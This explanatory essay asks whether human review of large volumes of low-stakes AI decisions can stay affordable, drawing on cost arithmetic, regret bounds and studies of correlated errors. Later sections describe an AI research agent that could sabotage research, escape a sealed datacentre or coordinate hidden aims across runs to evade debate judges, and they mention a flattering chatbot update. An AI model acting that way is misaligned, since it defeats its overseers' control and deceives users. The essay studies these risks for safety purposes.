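# Human review of large numbers of low-stakes AI decisions: whether it stays affordable as volume grows

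## The question and the basic arithmetic of review

Human review of AI decisions means that people check what an AI system has done, or is about to do, and correct any mistakes. Online platforms review some of the posts their software removes, software firms review AI-written code, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

There are now more decisions than people could read. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must file a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion such statements over 180 days, or 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The amount of code to review is growing too. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the company's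 typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read them, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

Some argue that people can manage the review of large numbers of AI decisions when the stakes are low. A setting is low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. In such a setting, they argue, people can review a small share of the decisions and use what they find to correct the system, while the cost of review grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

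### Decisions and reviews

A decision here means one output or action of an AI system that someone could judge right or wrong by itself, such as a command run, a message sent or a claim refused. Where one decision ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. Anthropic had to make that choice for its programming agent, Claude Code, when it settled what the agent's safety check should examine each time. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a chain of commands counts as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the check has to evaluate the program as well as the short instruction that starts it.

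One of Anthropic's examples shows how much the judgement of a single decision can depend on context. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The command looks routine unless the reviewer also reads the request and notices that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Treating a larger unit, such as the whole afternoon's work, as one decision would mean fewer reviews, but each would take longer, so an operator saves nothing just by counting differently.

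A review is a person's judgement of one decision. It can come before the decision takes effect, as an approval, or afterwards, as an audit. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, places most emphasis on the time before an output takes effect, because an operator can still prevent the harm then.

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before running commands or modifying files, which by Anthropic's account meant dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day for each developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. Edits to files inside the user's own project skip that check. Instead of approving these edits in advance, the developer can audit them later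 through version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of the files.

Content moderation relies heavily on review after the fact, with platforms removing or restricting content first and users then able to contest the decision. In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the European Commission counted almost 50 million decisions that platforms had reversed in two years. That figure cannot serve as an error rate, because users contest the decisions they dislike, so the contested cases are not a random sample.

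An approval protects only the decision it covers, so an operator who approves one command in a thousand leaves the other 999 unguarded. An audit comes too late to prevent the decision it covers, though sometimes in time to reverse it. Audits are more valuable for what they let people infer about the decisions nobody read, and for the changes people make to the system as a result. The argument that review can stay affordable therefore relies mainly on audits and reserves approvals for decisions that could do grave harm.

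### What review costs

The cost of review is a product of three quantities:

**total cost = N × review rate × c**

Here N is the volume, the number of decisions in the period. The review rate is the share of those decisions that people review, and c is the cost of one review in time or money. N times the review rate is m, the number of reviews, so the identity can also be written as total cost = m × c.

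Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing every decision would take about 33,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing one in a thousand would take about 33 hours a day, or four to five people. The EU's fully automated moderation decisions number about nine million a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 38,000 people, and reviewing one in a thousand would take about 38.

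Sampling thus greatly reduces the time review takes at any given volume, but by itself it doesn't stop that time from growing with volume. If volume rises tenfold and people still review one decision in a thousand, they need ten times the hours. The table gives the daily hours of reading under four policies, at two minutes a review.

| Decisions a day | Review all | Review 1 in 1,000 | Review 1,000, whatever the volume | Review as many as the square root of the volume |
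|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33,333 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 million | 333,333 | 333 | 33 | 105 |
| 100 million | 3,333,333 | 3,333 | 33 | 333 |

Under both of the last two policies, cost is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than volume or not at all, so the cost per decision falls towards zero. With the square-root policy, a hundredfold rise in volume raises review hours only tenfold, because the review rate drops from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. This arithmetic does not show whether such a low rate is good enough.

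*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a condition closely related to this identity. It states that substantive review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one takes and C is the reviewer time available. Past that point, some outputs go unreviewed or reviewers read each one less thoroughly. L includes the time needed to read an output, work out what kind of statement it makes and hence what standard applies, judge it by that standard, and act on the judgement, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. An accurate figure for c would include all of this too.

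Naito studies patent offices, courts and academic peer review, where anyone may submit and every submission needs proper scrutiny. Submissions can jump within a month. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito proves that if the load on reviewers grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by a constant amount each year, load eventually exceeds capacity. A one-off increase in capacity or cut in load only postpones that point. If load grows 30% a year and staffing is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff at the outset delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years.

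Reviewing one item in twenty instead of every item is such a cut. By the same formula, a fixed rate of one in a thousand delays the problem by about 26 years if volume grows 30% a year, and by three years if it grows tenfold every year. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, so these figures are not forecasts for any particular office. But the result about growth is algebra, and it applies to any system whose operator keeps the review rate fixed. To keep cost growing more slowly than volume, the operator must lower the rate as volume rises or keep reducing the cost of each review.

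### Throughput and latency

Review can fall short on throughput, which is how many reviews of a given quality people can do on a given budget, or on latency, which is how late the results arrive. Buck Shlegeris makes this distinction in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. The cost identity covers only throughput.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports signs that human review is under strain in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while human review comments per line fell. This measure is indirect, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

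For audits, it helps to measure latency as k, the number of decisions the system makes before the results of review can change its behaviour. Suppose two teams each audit 1,000 decisions a day from a system that makes a million, so their throughput is the same. One team's findings change its system within an hour, during which the system makes about 42,000 decisions. The other team's findings wait for a monthly update, and its system makes 30 million decisions in that time. If a new fault makes 1% of decisions wrong, the first system makes about 420 bad decisions before review can change it, and the second makes 300,000. The value of k also grows with volume, so a one-day delay means a million decisions today and ten million once the system runs ten times as fast.

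Requiring approvals delays the work itself. An agent that needs a hundred approvals, at two minutes each, waits for more than three hours even if a reviewer is always free, and Shlegeris notes that such waiting can make agents substantially less efficient. He adds that late verdicts also worsen training when developers continually update a system from reviewers' judgements. When reviewers are scarce, operators must choose between reviewing more decisions and reviewing them sooner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, advise operators to set a maximum review load per reviewer. When the work exceeds that load, the operator can accept longer delays, pause some of the agents or bring in more reviewers.

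### The argument in six premises

The problem of scarce review entered AI safety research under the name "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described an office-cleaning robot whose user would need hours to judge each result properly. Its designers must therefore train it on a few thorough judgements and many signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In 2021 the researcher Paul Christiano defined the low-stakes case as one in which the damage AI systems can do before retraining is small compared with the total value at stake.

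The meaning of the name has since shifted. Bodkin and colleagues note that by 2022 researchers were using it for the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before systems reach that level, and they know of no published work on how human reviewers could keep up, for instance where AI systems write the code and run the experiments in AI research. Naito's paper, two months older, comes close, but approaches the problem through institutions. Shlegeris had also argued that the central case involves many actions, each of which people would eventually understand given enough time.

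Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the same shortage. Human oversight will be too costly to apply to every action of a very powerful model. A limited amount will probably suffice to prevent harm in the average case, and it may still miss rare failures that do significant harm. The argument for affordable review depends on keeping those two apart. Spelled out, it has six premises:

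1. **Only average behaviour matters.** No small number of decisions can do much damage, so an operator can tolerate individual mistakes as long as the error rate, the share of decisions that a careful reviewer would call wrong, stays low over time.
2. **A sample that need not grow with volume measures average behaviour.** If 1,000 reviews give a good enough estimate of the error rate for a million decisions, they do so for a hundred million.
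3. **What reviewers find corrects the system before it does much harm.** Operators retrain the system, change its instructions or withdraw a feature, and they do so soon enough that few bad decisions pile up first.
4. **Decisions that could do grave harm alone are recognisable and few.** A rule, a risk score or the AI system's own request can send them to a person before they take effect, a step known as escalation.
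5. **One review costs at most a fixed amount.** The cost c has a ceiling, and the ceiling holds as the systems become more capable and their work longer and more intricate.
6. **Reviewers' verdicts are mostly right, and reviewers share no blind spot.** Individual slips then tend to cancel out over many reviews, which they would not do if every reviewer missed the same kind of mistake.

The conclusion is that the cost of review grows more slowly than volume.

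The first premise usually depends on the fourth, because few real systems are free of dangerous actions. A programming agent that mostly edits text, for example, can also delete a database. Escalation is meant to remove such actions from the stream, so that the remaining ones are low-stakes and reviewing a sample is enough.

The cost then has two parts, the sampled reviews and the escalated ones, and is at most their combined number times the ceiling on c. The total grows more slowly than volume only if both numbers do. "Few" in the fourth premise must therefore mean a share of decisions that falls as volume grows, because with a constant share, however small, escalations grow as fast as volume. If one decision in 10,000 needs individual approval, that is 100 a day at a million daily decisions and 10,000 a day at a hundred million.

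An operator could eliminate the cost of review by reviewing nothing. The premises about average behaviour, timely correction and sound verdicts are meant to rule this out. They support the claim that the few reviews people can afford are enough to keep the system's behaviour acceptable.

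## What makes a decision low-stakes

The argument's first premise, that only average behaviour matters, depends on how much harm a few decisions can do. Christiano turned this premise into a formula that combines the harm one decision can do with the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it.

### Christiano's definition

An AI system receives a sequence of inputs, x[1] to x[N], and answers each with an output, y[1] to y[N]. The definition compares it with an aligned system, meaning one that does what people want of it, and uses three further quantities:

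- U[t](y) is the expected utility, or how well things go on average, if the system gives output y at step t and behaves well at every step after that.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the largest difference one output can make. At any step, the best and worst possible outputs differ in U by at most ρ.
- k is the latency. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

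The goal is to keep the regret, the total utility lost compared with the aligned system, within this bound:

**regret = O(ρ × k × √N)**

The O means "at most some constant multiple of", however large N becomes.

Because U is calculated assuming good behaviour afterwards, only harm that good behaviour cannot undo counts towards a decision's stakes. If an agent deletes a file that has a backup, a well-behaved system restores it and the loss is a few minutes' work, but if there is no backup, the loss is the full value of the file.

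This choice also lets us add up the losses. We start with a history in which the aligned system makes all N decisions. Replacing its first decision with the actual system's, and leaving the rest unchanged, lowers utility by at most ρ. We then replace the second decision, the third and so on, losing at most ρ each time. After N replacements, the history is the one that really happened, so the regret is the sum of N losses, none larger than ρ. Sums of this kind are the subject of online learning theory, the mathematics of making a long series of choices while learning from feedback on the earlier ones.

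A setting is low-stakes when ρk, the most damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. If a system can wrongly refund at most $50 per claim and handles 10,000 claims before retraining, ρk is $500,000, a loss that a large insurer can absorb but that would be too much for a small shop. The condition also excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control, since retraining would then come too late.

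### How the loss shrinks as volume grows

If all N decisions were as bad as possible, the loss would be ρN. Ignoring constants, Christiano's bound is k/√N of this worst-case loss. With k = 10,000, the bound is about 32% of the worst case at a billion decisions and 1% at a trillion. Below 100 million decisions (k²), the bound exceeds the worst case and so provides no guarantee.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. The theory is most complete for convex losses, whose graph is bowl-shaped, so that a learner that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. For such losses and a fixed delay, the best achievable regret is of order √(N(k + 1)), a result that Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace back to 2002. The latency thus belongs under the square root. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) reaches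 the same rate by a finer analysis that replaces the square of the delay with the delay itself in the main term of the bound. With k = 10,000 the difference is a factor of 100:

| Decisions (N) | Share of the worst case, k/√N | Share of the worst case, √(k/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 32% | 0.3% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |

Running the system for longer reduces its loss as a share of the worst case, but running it faster does not, unless the operator also shortens the delay. At a million decisions a day and a one-day delay, k is a million, and by the tighter bound the system loses about 3% of the worst case over a billion decisions. If the operator runs it ten times as fast for the same length of time, k and N both rise tenfold, so the share stays at 3% and the total loss grows in step with volume. By Christiano's looser bound,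 the share itself would rise.

Both bounds hold only if every decision gets feedback. This is a serious gap in the argument about affordable review, in which people check one decision in a thousand or fewer. Learning from so few reviews needs a separate mathematical analysis. A learner also learns more slowly when it finds out only how bad its own choice was, and not which way to change it. With such feedback, the bound Ryabchenko and colleagues prove for convex losses grows with N to the power of three quarters instead of one half. A reviewer who only marks outputs right or wrong gives roughly this kind of feedback.

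The feedback must also be correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts Christiano's definition and adds a term for mistakes that remain after training. If a share p of decisions stays wrong, the bound becomes O(ρk√N + ρpN). The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and faster retraining doesn't reduce it. With ρ at $1 and p at 0.1%, it is $1 million for a billion decisions and $1 billion for a trillion.

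### Why retraining might be enough

Christiano wanted a case that isolates one part of the alignment problem, which is finding a good objective (a way of scoring decisions that matches what people want). The other part is making a system pursue that objective reliably in new situations. He argues that developers can largely set the second part aside when stakes are low.

Suppose a firm changes its returns policy and its customer-service system goes on quoting the old one. The inputs now differ from those the system trained on, and some of its answers are wrong. Developers collect the new cases, score them and retrain the system, which then adapts. Each wrong answer does little harm, so the total harm during the adjustment is also small. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described this as constant retraining while the system acts, with any bad behaviour going back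 into the training data. Developers don't have to foresee the tricky cases, as long as they score them correctly when they arrive.

He concedes that nobody can compute the true utilities, since some effects of a decision appear only years later. The realistic aim is to do as well as the aligned system, judged by the best estimate available at the time.

His other caveat is that the proof does not cover neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. It satisfies a √N bound for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice. He argues that when training fails to find the best solution, the failure limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory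 alignment method also needs an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He said that the experiments he knew of were consistent with this view and that contrary evidence could change his mind.

*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) proves that regret of order √N is achievable for non-convex losses if the learner can use a procedure that finds near-best solutions to the data so far. The learner must add randomness to its choices, because no deterministic method works, and the procedure must become more accurate as N grows. The result supports Christiano's claim about how fast loss shrinks, but it offers no usable guarantee for a large network. The bound also grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.5, so with a billion parameters, ignoring constants, it is uninformative until the system has made about 10²⁷ decisions.

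The experimental evidence has become less favourable since 2021. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they had lost so much of their ability to learn that they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, a simulated robot ant learned to walk but later failed every attempt, even though training had continued. Penalising large parameters helped avoid this damage in many cases, but continually resetting a small fraction of the network's little-used units worked best.

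Developers can also discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice. Each round may cost millions of dollars for a large language model, and a developer who can afford to retrain only rarely has a larger k.

In those experiments, tasks usually changed abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next on four benchmarks and found a much smaller loss of learning ability. Christiano's expectation is therefore more plausible when inputs change gradually than when they change abruptly, although developers who use the protective methods may be able to handle both kinds of change. Neither study tested large language models of the kind that now make decisions at high volume.

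### What low stakes are confused with

A system that is rarely wrong can still be high-stakes. In his interview with Filan, Christiano gives the example of a system that decides to start killing everyone on one decision in a quadrillion. Its error rate is almost zero, and no affordable sample would reveal the problem. A system that picks the wrong thumbnail for a third of all videos is unreliable but low-stakes. The error rate p measures how often decisions go wrong, while ρ is an upper limit on the harm a single wrong decision can do.

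How easy a decision is to review is separate from how high its stakes are. A reviewer can see within seconds that a command would erase a company's only customer database. An email may be much harder to judge, even though a bad one would do little harm. Christiano points out that a person can judge an email on reading it, after seeing the reply, or three years later by its effect on a friendship, and that an AI system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know better than the person what gets a response. He places an infrastructure bill at the other extreme, because even a thousand human readers might not be able to tell which of two drafts is better. Low stakes limit the damage from misjudging one item, but they do not make the judgement correct. Christiano warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could still deteriorate in a thousand small steps that nobody understands.

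Reversibility lowers ρ, because U accounts for later repairs, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for low stakes. Nobody can unsend a slightly clumsy email, but sending one hardly matters. A firm can reverse a share purchase by selling the shares, but perhaps at a ruinous loss. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems largely by their intended use, so its risk categories can differ from the stakes for the operator. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk because a rejection may be serious for the applicant, even though one rejection does the employer little harm. Share-trading software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it can bankrupt its owner within an hour. An operator who reads "not high-risk" as "low-stakes" may supervise such a system far too little.

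### The same decision in different settings

Christiano told Filan that he likes the low-stakes assumption because it is a fact about the domain where people use an algorithm. To satisfy it, developers have to show that nothing in the setting lets their system do great damage quickly, rather than assume that the system has good intentions.

A decision can therefore become high-stakes without any change in its content. Suppose an agent wrongly switches off a nightly backup. If someone corrects this the next morning, the firm has missed one backup, but if the backup stays off for three months and a disk then fails, the firm loses three months of data. Slow correction raises ρ because the harm from a single decision grows until someone reverses it. It also raises k because the agent has time to repeat the mistake on other machines.

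A customer email is usually low-stakes. If an email system can promise at most $20 in refunds per message and sends 10,000 messages before its developers can change it, the firm risks at most $200,000 in refunds. If the system can also attach customer records or agree to contracts, the $20 limit no longer bounds ρ, and messages that do either need approval. A template that goes to a million customers also needs care, because approving it once affects all of them.

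A trade can also look harmless on its own. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how a broker lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight's automated router had 212 customer orders to fill. It did not record that it had filled them, so it kept sending more orders, about 4 million of which were executed. The average loss was about $115 a trade, a trivial sum for a firm that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

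Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average before it stopped the router, so stopping it after one minute would probably have saved most of the money. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At its average pace, the router added $2 million in positions in about a second. The SEC said the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The trades also moved prices, by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made over half of all trades, so how much one trade could cost depended on how many came before it.

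The trouble began when a technician copied new software to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had rolled out the software in stages from 27 July, which should have limited the damage. But the fault did not show up in the earlier stages, because the orders that would trigger the old function did not arrive until a new trading programme opened on 1 August. Latency is therefore measured from when a fault can first show up.

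Dividing work into smaller decisions does not make a setting low-stakes, because the total damage before correction stays the same. The incident can be counted as 4 million trading decisions that cost about $115 each, or as one code change that cost $460 million. A code change can do little harm while it waits in a separate branch for tests and a reviewer, but the same change on a live trading server could be the most expensive decision the firm ever makes.

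A step in training another AI system is the hardest of these cases. One adjustment to a training run rarely matters, but a flaw that survives into the finished model can affect every decision that model makes. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch conditions under which AI research by an AI agent might still count as low-stakes. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. Operators then reset the datacentre. AI systems debate every action the agent takes, a model that imitates human judges decides the outcome, and developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. The paper must pass several further debates before anyone uses it.

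Buhl and colleagues then assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and that sabotaging the research would take some minimum number of bad actions. If a run has 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, about ten will be bad. If sabotage requires 100, independent errors would almost never reach that number. But the average would also be 0.1% if every action were bad in one run out of a thousand and no action were bad in the others. The argument therefore holds only if the error rate stays low within each run, which the continual retraining is meant to ensure.

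The sketch has other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. The agent may become more capable during deployment and need fewer actions to do harm, or it may interfere with the resets and accumulate small distortions over many runs. The authors doubt that the low-stakes condition will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For less capable systems, the condition depends on the isolation, the resets and the checks on what leaves the datacentre. If developers let the agent's changes go straight into a model that millions of people use, the same training step is no longer low-stakes.

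## Small errors that add up

Christiano tests his own low-stakes assumption with a thought experiment about a world with so many safeguards that nobody can quickly make a big change to infrastructure, government or how individuals make decisions. Any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, so no AI system could seize power with one surprising move. But if people cannot understand what the systems are doing, the world can still get steadily worse through many small changes.

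Every decision in that world is low-stakes. Reviewing as many of the pieces as people liked and retraining the systems every night would not help, because the reviewers would approve the harmful pieces along with the good ones. The argument's first premise, that only average behaviour matters, therefore offers little protection without the sixth, that reviewers' verdicts are mostly right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that as AI replaces human thought and labour in one area after another, people could lose their influence over the institutions they depend on, even without a single transformative advance in AI. The argument is about where present trends could lead, and nobody can test it directly.

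In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville had 19 language models edit real documents from 52 professional fields. Each edit was paired with one that reversed it, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again, so a perfect editor would always get back to the original. After 20 edits, three leading models of the time had lost 25% of the content on average. GPT 5.4 scored 94% for similarity to the original after two edits, 79% after ten and 72% after twenty.

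Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so a user who checked one edit in twenty could easily have found none of them. Most of the models handled Python code without loss, and newer models may do better on other tasks too. The damage matters less if someone kept the original.

### Four claims about a sealed datacentre

The fullest attempt to rely on low stakes is the one Buhl and colleagues sketch for an AI agent that does AI research in a sealed datacentre. They present it as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Each 12-hour run should replace one to two weeks of human work. To show that the arrangement is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

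1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, nearly as well as anyone could play it.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ (epsilon prime) of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift above a higher limit, ε, because developers keep training the agent on what it does.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

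The gap between ε′ and ε allows for new situations, in which the agent may do worse until it has been trained on them. The fourth claim concerns low stakes. Buhl and colleagues consider that the agent could do serious harm by producing false research, smuggling out malicious code or escaping from the datacentre, but they work through only the first. The agent might fake data, set up misleading experiments or put bugs in the code, but it would have to avoid being caught in the debates.

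The sketch defines Z as the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. The developer must show that Z is large and that the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run. The sketch gives no figure for Z, which a developer would have to estimate by working out in detail how sabotage could succeed.

### How many errors one run can contain

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 1% and sabotage requires 200 bad actions. The agent will make about 100 errors on average. If errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Sabotage would then require an error count ten standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷.

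This calculation no longer holds if errors have even a slight tendency to occur together. If n is the number of actions and r is the correlation between any two actions' errors, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. With 10,000 actions and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100. A run with 200 errors is then just one standard deviation above the average.

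The table shows what happens if errors come in groups, for instance because the agent misunderstands an instruction and gets every action that depends on it wrong. Each group of actions has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right, so the average stays at 100 errors a run.

| Actions that go right or wrong together | Chance of at least 200 errors in a run |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ |
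| 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 200 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 (the whole run) | 1% |

The last row, where all the errors fall in one run out of a hundred, is safer than the middle rows. In those rows, one or two misunderstandings are enough to reach Z, and such misunderstandings are fairly common.

If the errors might not be independent, an average of 100 guarantees only that the chance of reaching 200 is at most 100/200, or 50%. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given multiple of its average. To guarantee a chance of at most one in a million with the threshold Z still at 200, the developer would need an error rate of one in 50 million.

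If the debates expose a mistake, continued training should stop the agent from making it soon after the next update, so the latency k roughly limits how long a group of such errors can last. With an update every ten actions, the cases in the third row of the table and below become unlikely for these mistakes. The limit does not apply to mistakes that the debates reward.

A low-stakes setting can become a high-stakes one as uncorrected errors accumulate. Once the agent has taken 199 bad actions that nobody has undone, one more completes the sabotage, so the harm a single decision can do (Christiano's ρ) is now the whole loss. The setting is low-stakes only while the number of uncorrected errors stays well below Z. Buhl and colleagues therefore reset both the agent and the datacentre after each run. Without these resets, at 100 errors a run, the expected total would reach 200 after two runs.

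### Why errors come together

Many AI decisions come from copies of one model, which share its weaknesses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Sharing a model was part of the cause, because giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the association between their failures. Using a different model from another company made no further difference. Some of the association could also come from the first agent's mistakes spoiling the second one's work.

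A single update can also change every copy of a model at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One flattering reply rarely matters, but the same fault could appear in any conversation that used the new version. OpenAI did correct the fault, as the argument for affordable review requires, but only after users had received such replies for three days.

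Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating a 1986 experiment. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on geometric tests of radar points. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

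In the new version, AI agents took the programmers' place. Ron and colleagues combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which made one attempt. They kept the 48 programs that passed all 200 preliminary tests and ran each on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Given how often each of the others failed, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs if their errors had been independent, but this happened on 429 inputs.

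The main cause was one geometrical mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the coding tools. Among the Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs. If the programs failed independently, this would happen on about three.

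Running three programs and taking the majority's answer still helped. Average failures fell from 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because programs with the same mistake outvoted any that were right. The study used a single specification, parts of which are ambiguous or especially hard, so the numbers may not apply to other tasks.

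The inputs were also random, so the failures of any one program would be scattered over time. In real use, similar inputs often arrive together. A firm that sends a long series of radar points in an arrangement the program gets wrong would get a long series of wrong answers. Similarly, Knight Capital's faulty router did no damage until the orders that triggered its old function began to arrive. How much errors cluster therefore depends on the stream of inputs as well as the model, and an operator cannot learn it from a test on random cases.

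Better models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

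Correlations between pairs can still understate how often everything fails at once, which is what matters for a threshold like Z. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

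People make correlated errors too, as the 1986 experiment showed, but AI systems' errors seem to be much more strongly correlated on some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would, compared with 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

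Agreement between models can create a risk even when no model has made a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that software developers who leave a choice to an AI model tend to end up with the same defaults, while their own choices remain varied. Each suggestion may be reasonable, and a reviewer who looked at any one of them would be right to approve it. But if thousands of projects adopt the same software library on a model's advice, a security flaw in that library affects all of them.

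### Choices that serve a hidden aim

The errors discussed so far coincide unintentionally, but Buhl and colleagues also have to consider an agent that arranges its errors deliberately. Continued training leaves only the bad actions that the judges fail to recognise, and in the worst case the agent could choose these to work together. Resets may not stop it from spreading such a plan over many runs, because each run uses a copy of the same model, which could make the same choice in the same situation without a message from an earlier run. The research papers also leave the datacentre by design, so a misleading claim in one survives the reset.

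Some of these choices would not count as errors. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Every piece of advice could be sound, while the system consistently avoids mentioning something the researchers have overlooked. Most open-ended tasks have many good answers, so a system with a hidden aim can do harm by choosing among them.

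The proposed remedy is to make such choices unpredictable. Suppose a project involves 1,000 choices, each between two equally good options, one of which slightly helps a hidden aim. The aim succeeds if the helpful option is chosen at least 600 times. A system that pursues the aim can choose that option every time, while one that chooses at random will choose it about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16, and will almost never reach 600.

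To encourage this, developers would train the system, Alice, in a game against another system, Bob. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers as evil, and then Alice answers. Bob wins if the test flags her answer and he can produce a similar one that scores as well and passes. Bob can exploit any predictable habit, so Alice does best to spread her choices over all the good answers.

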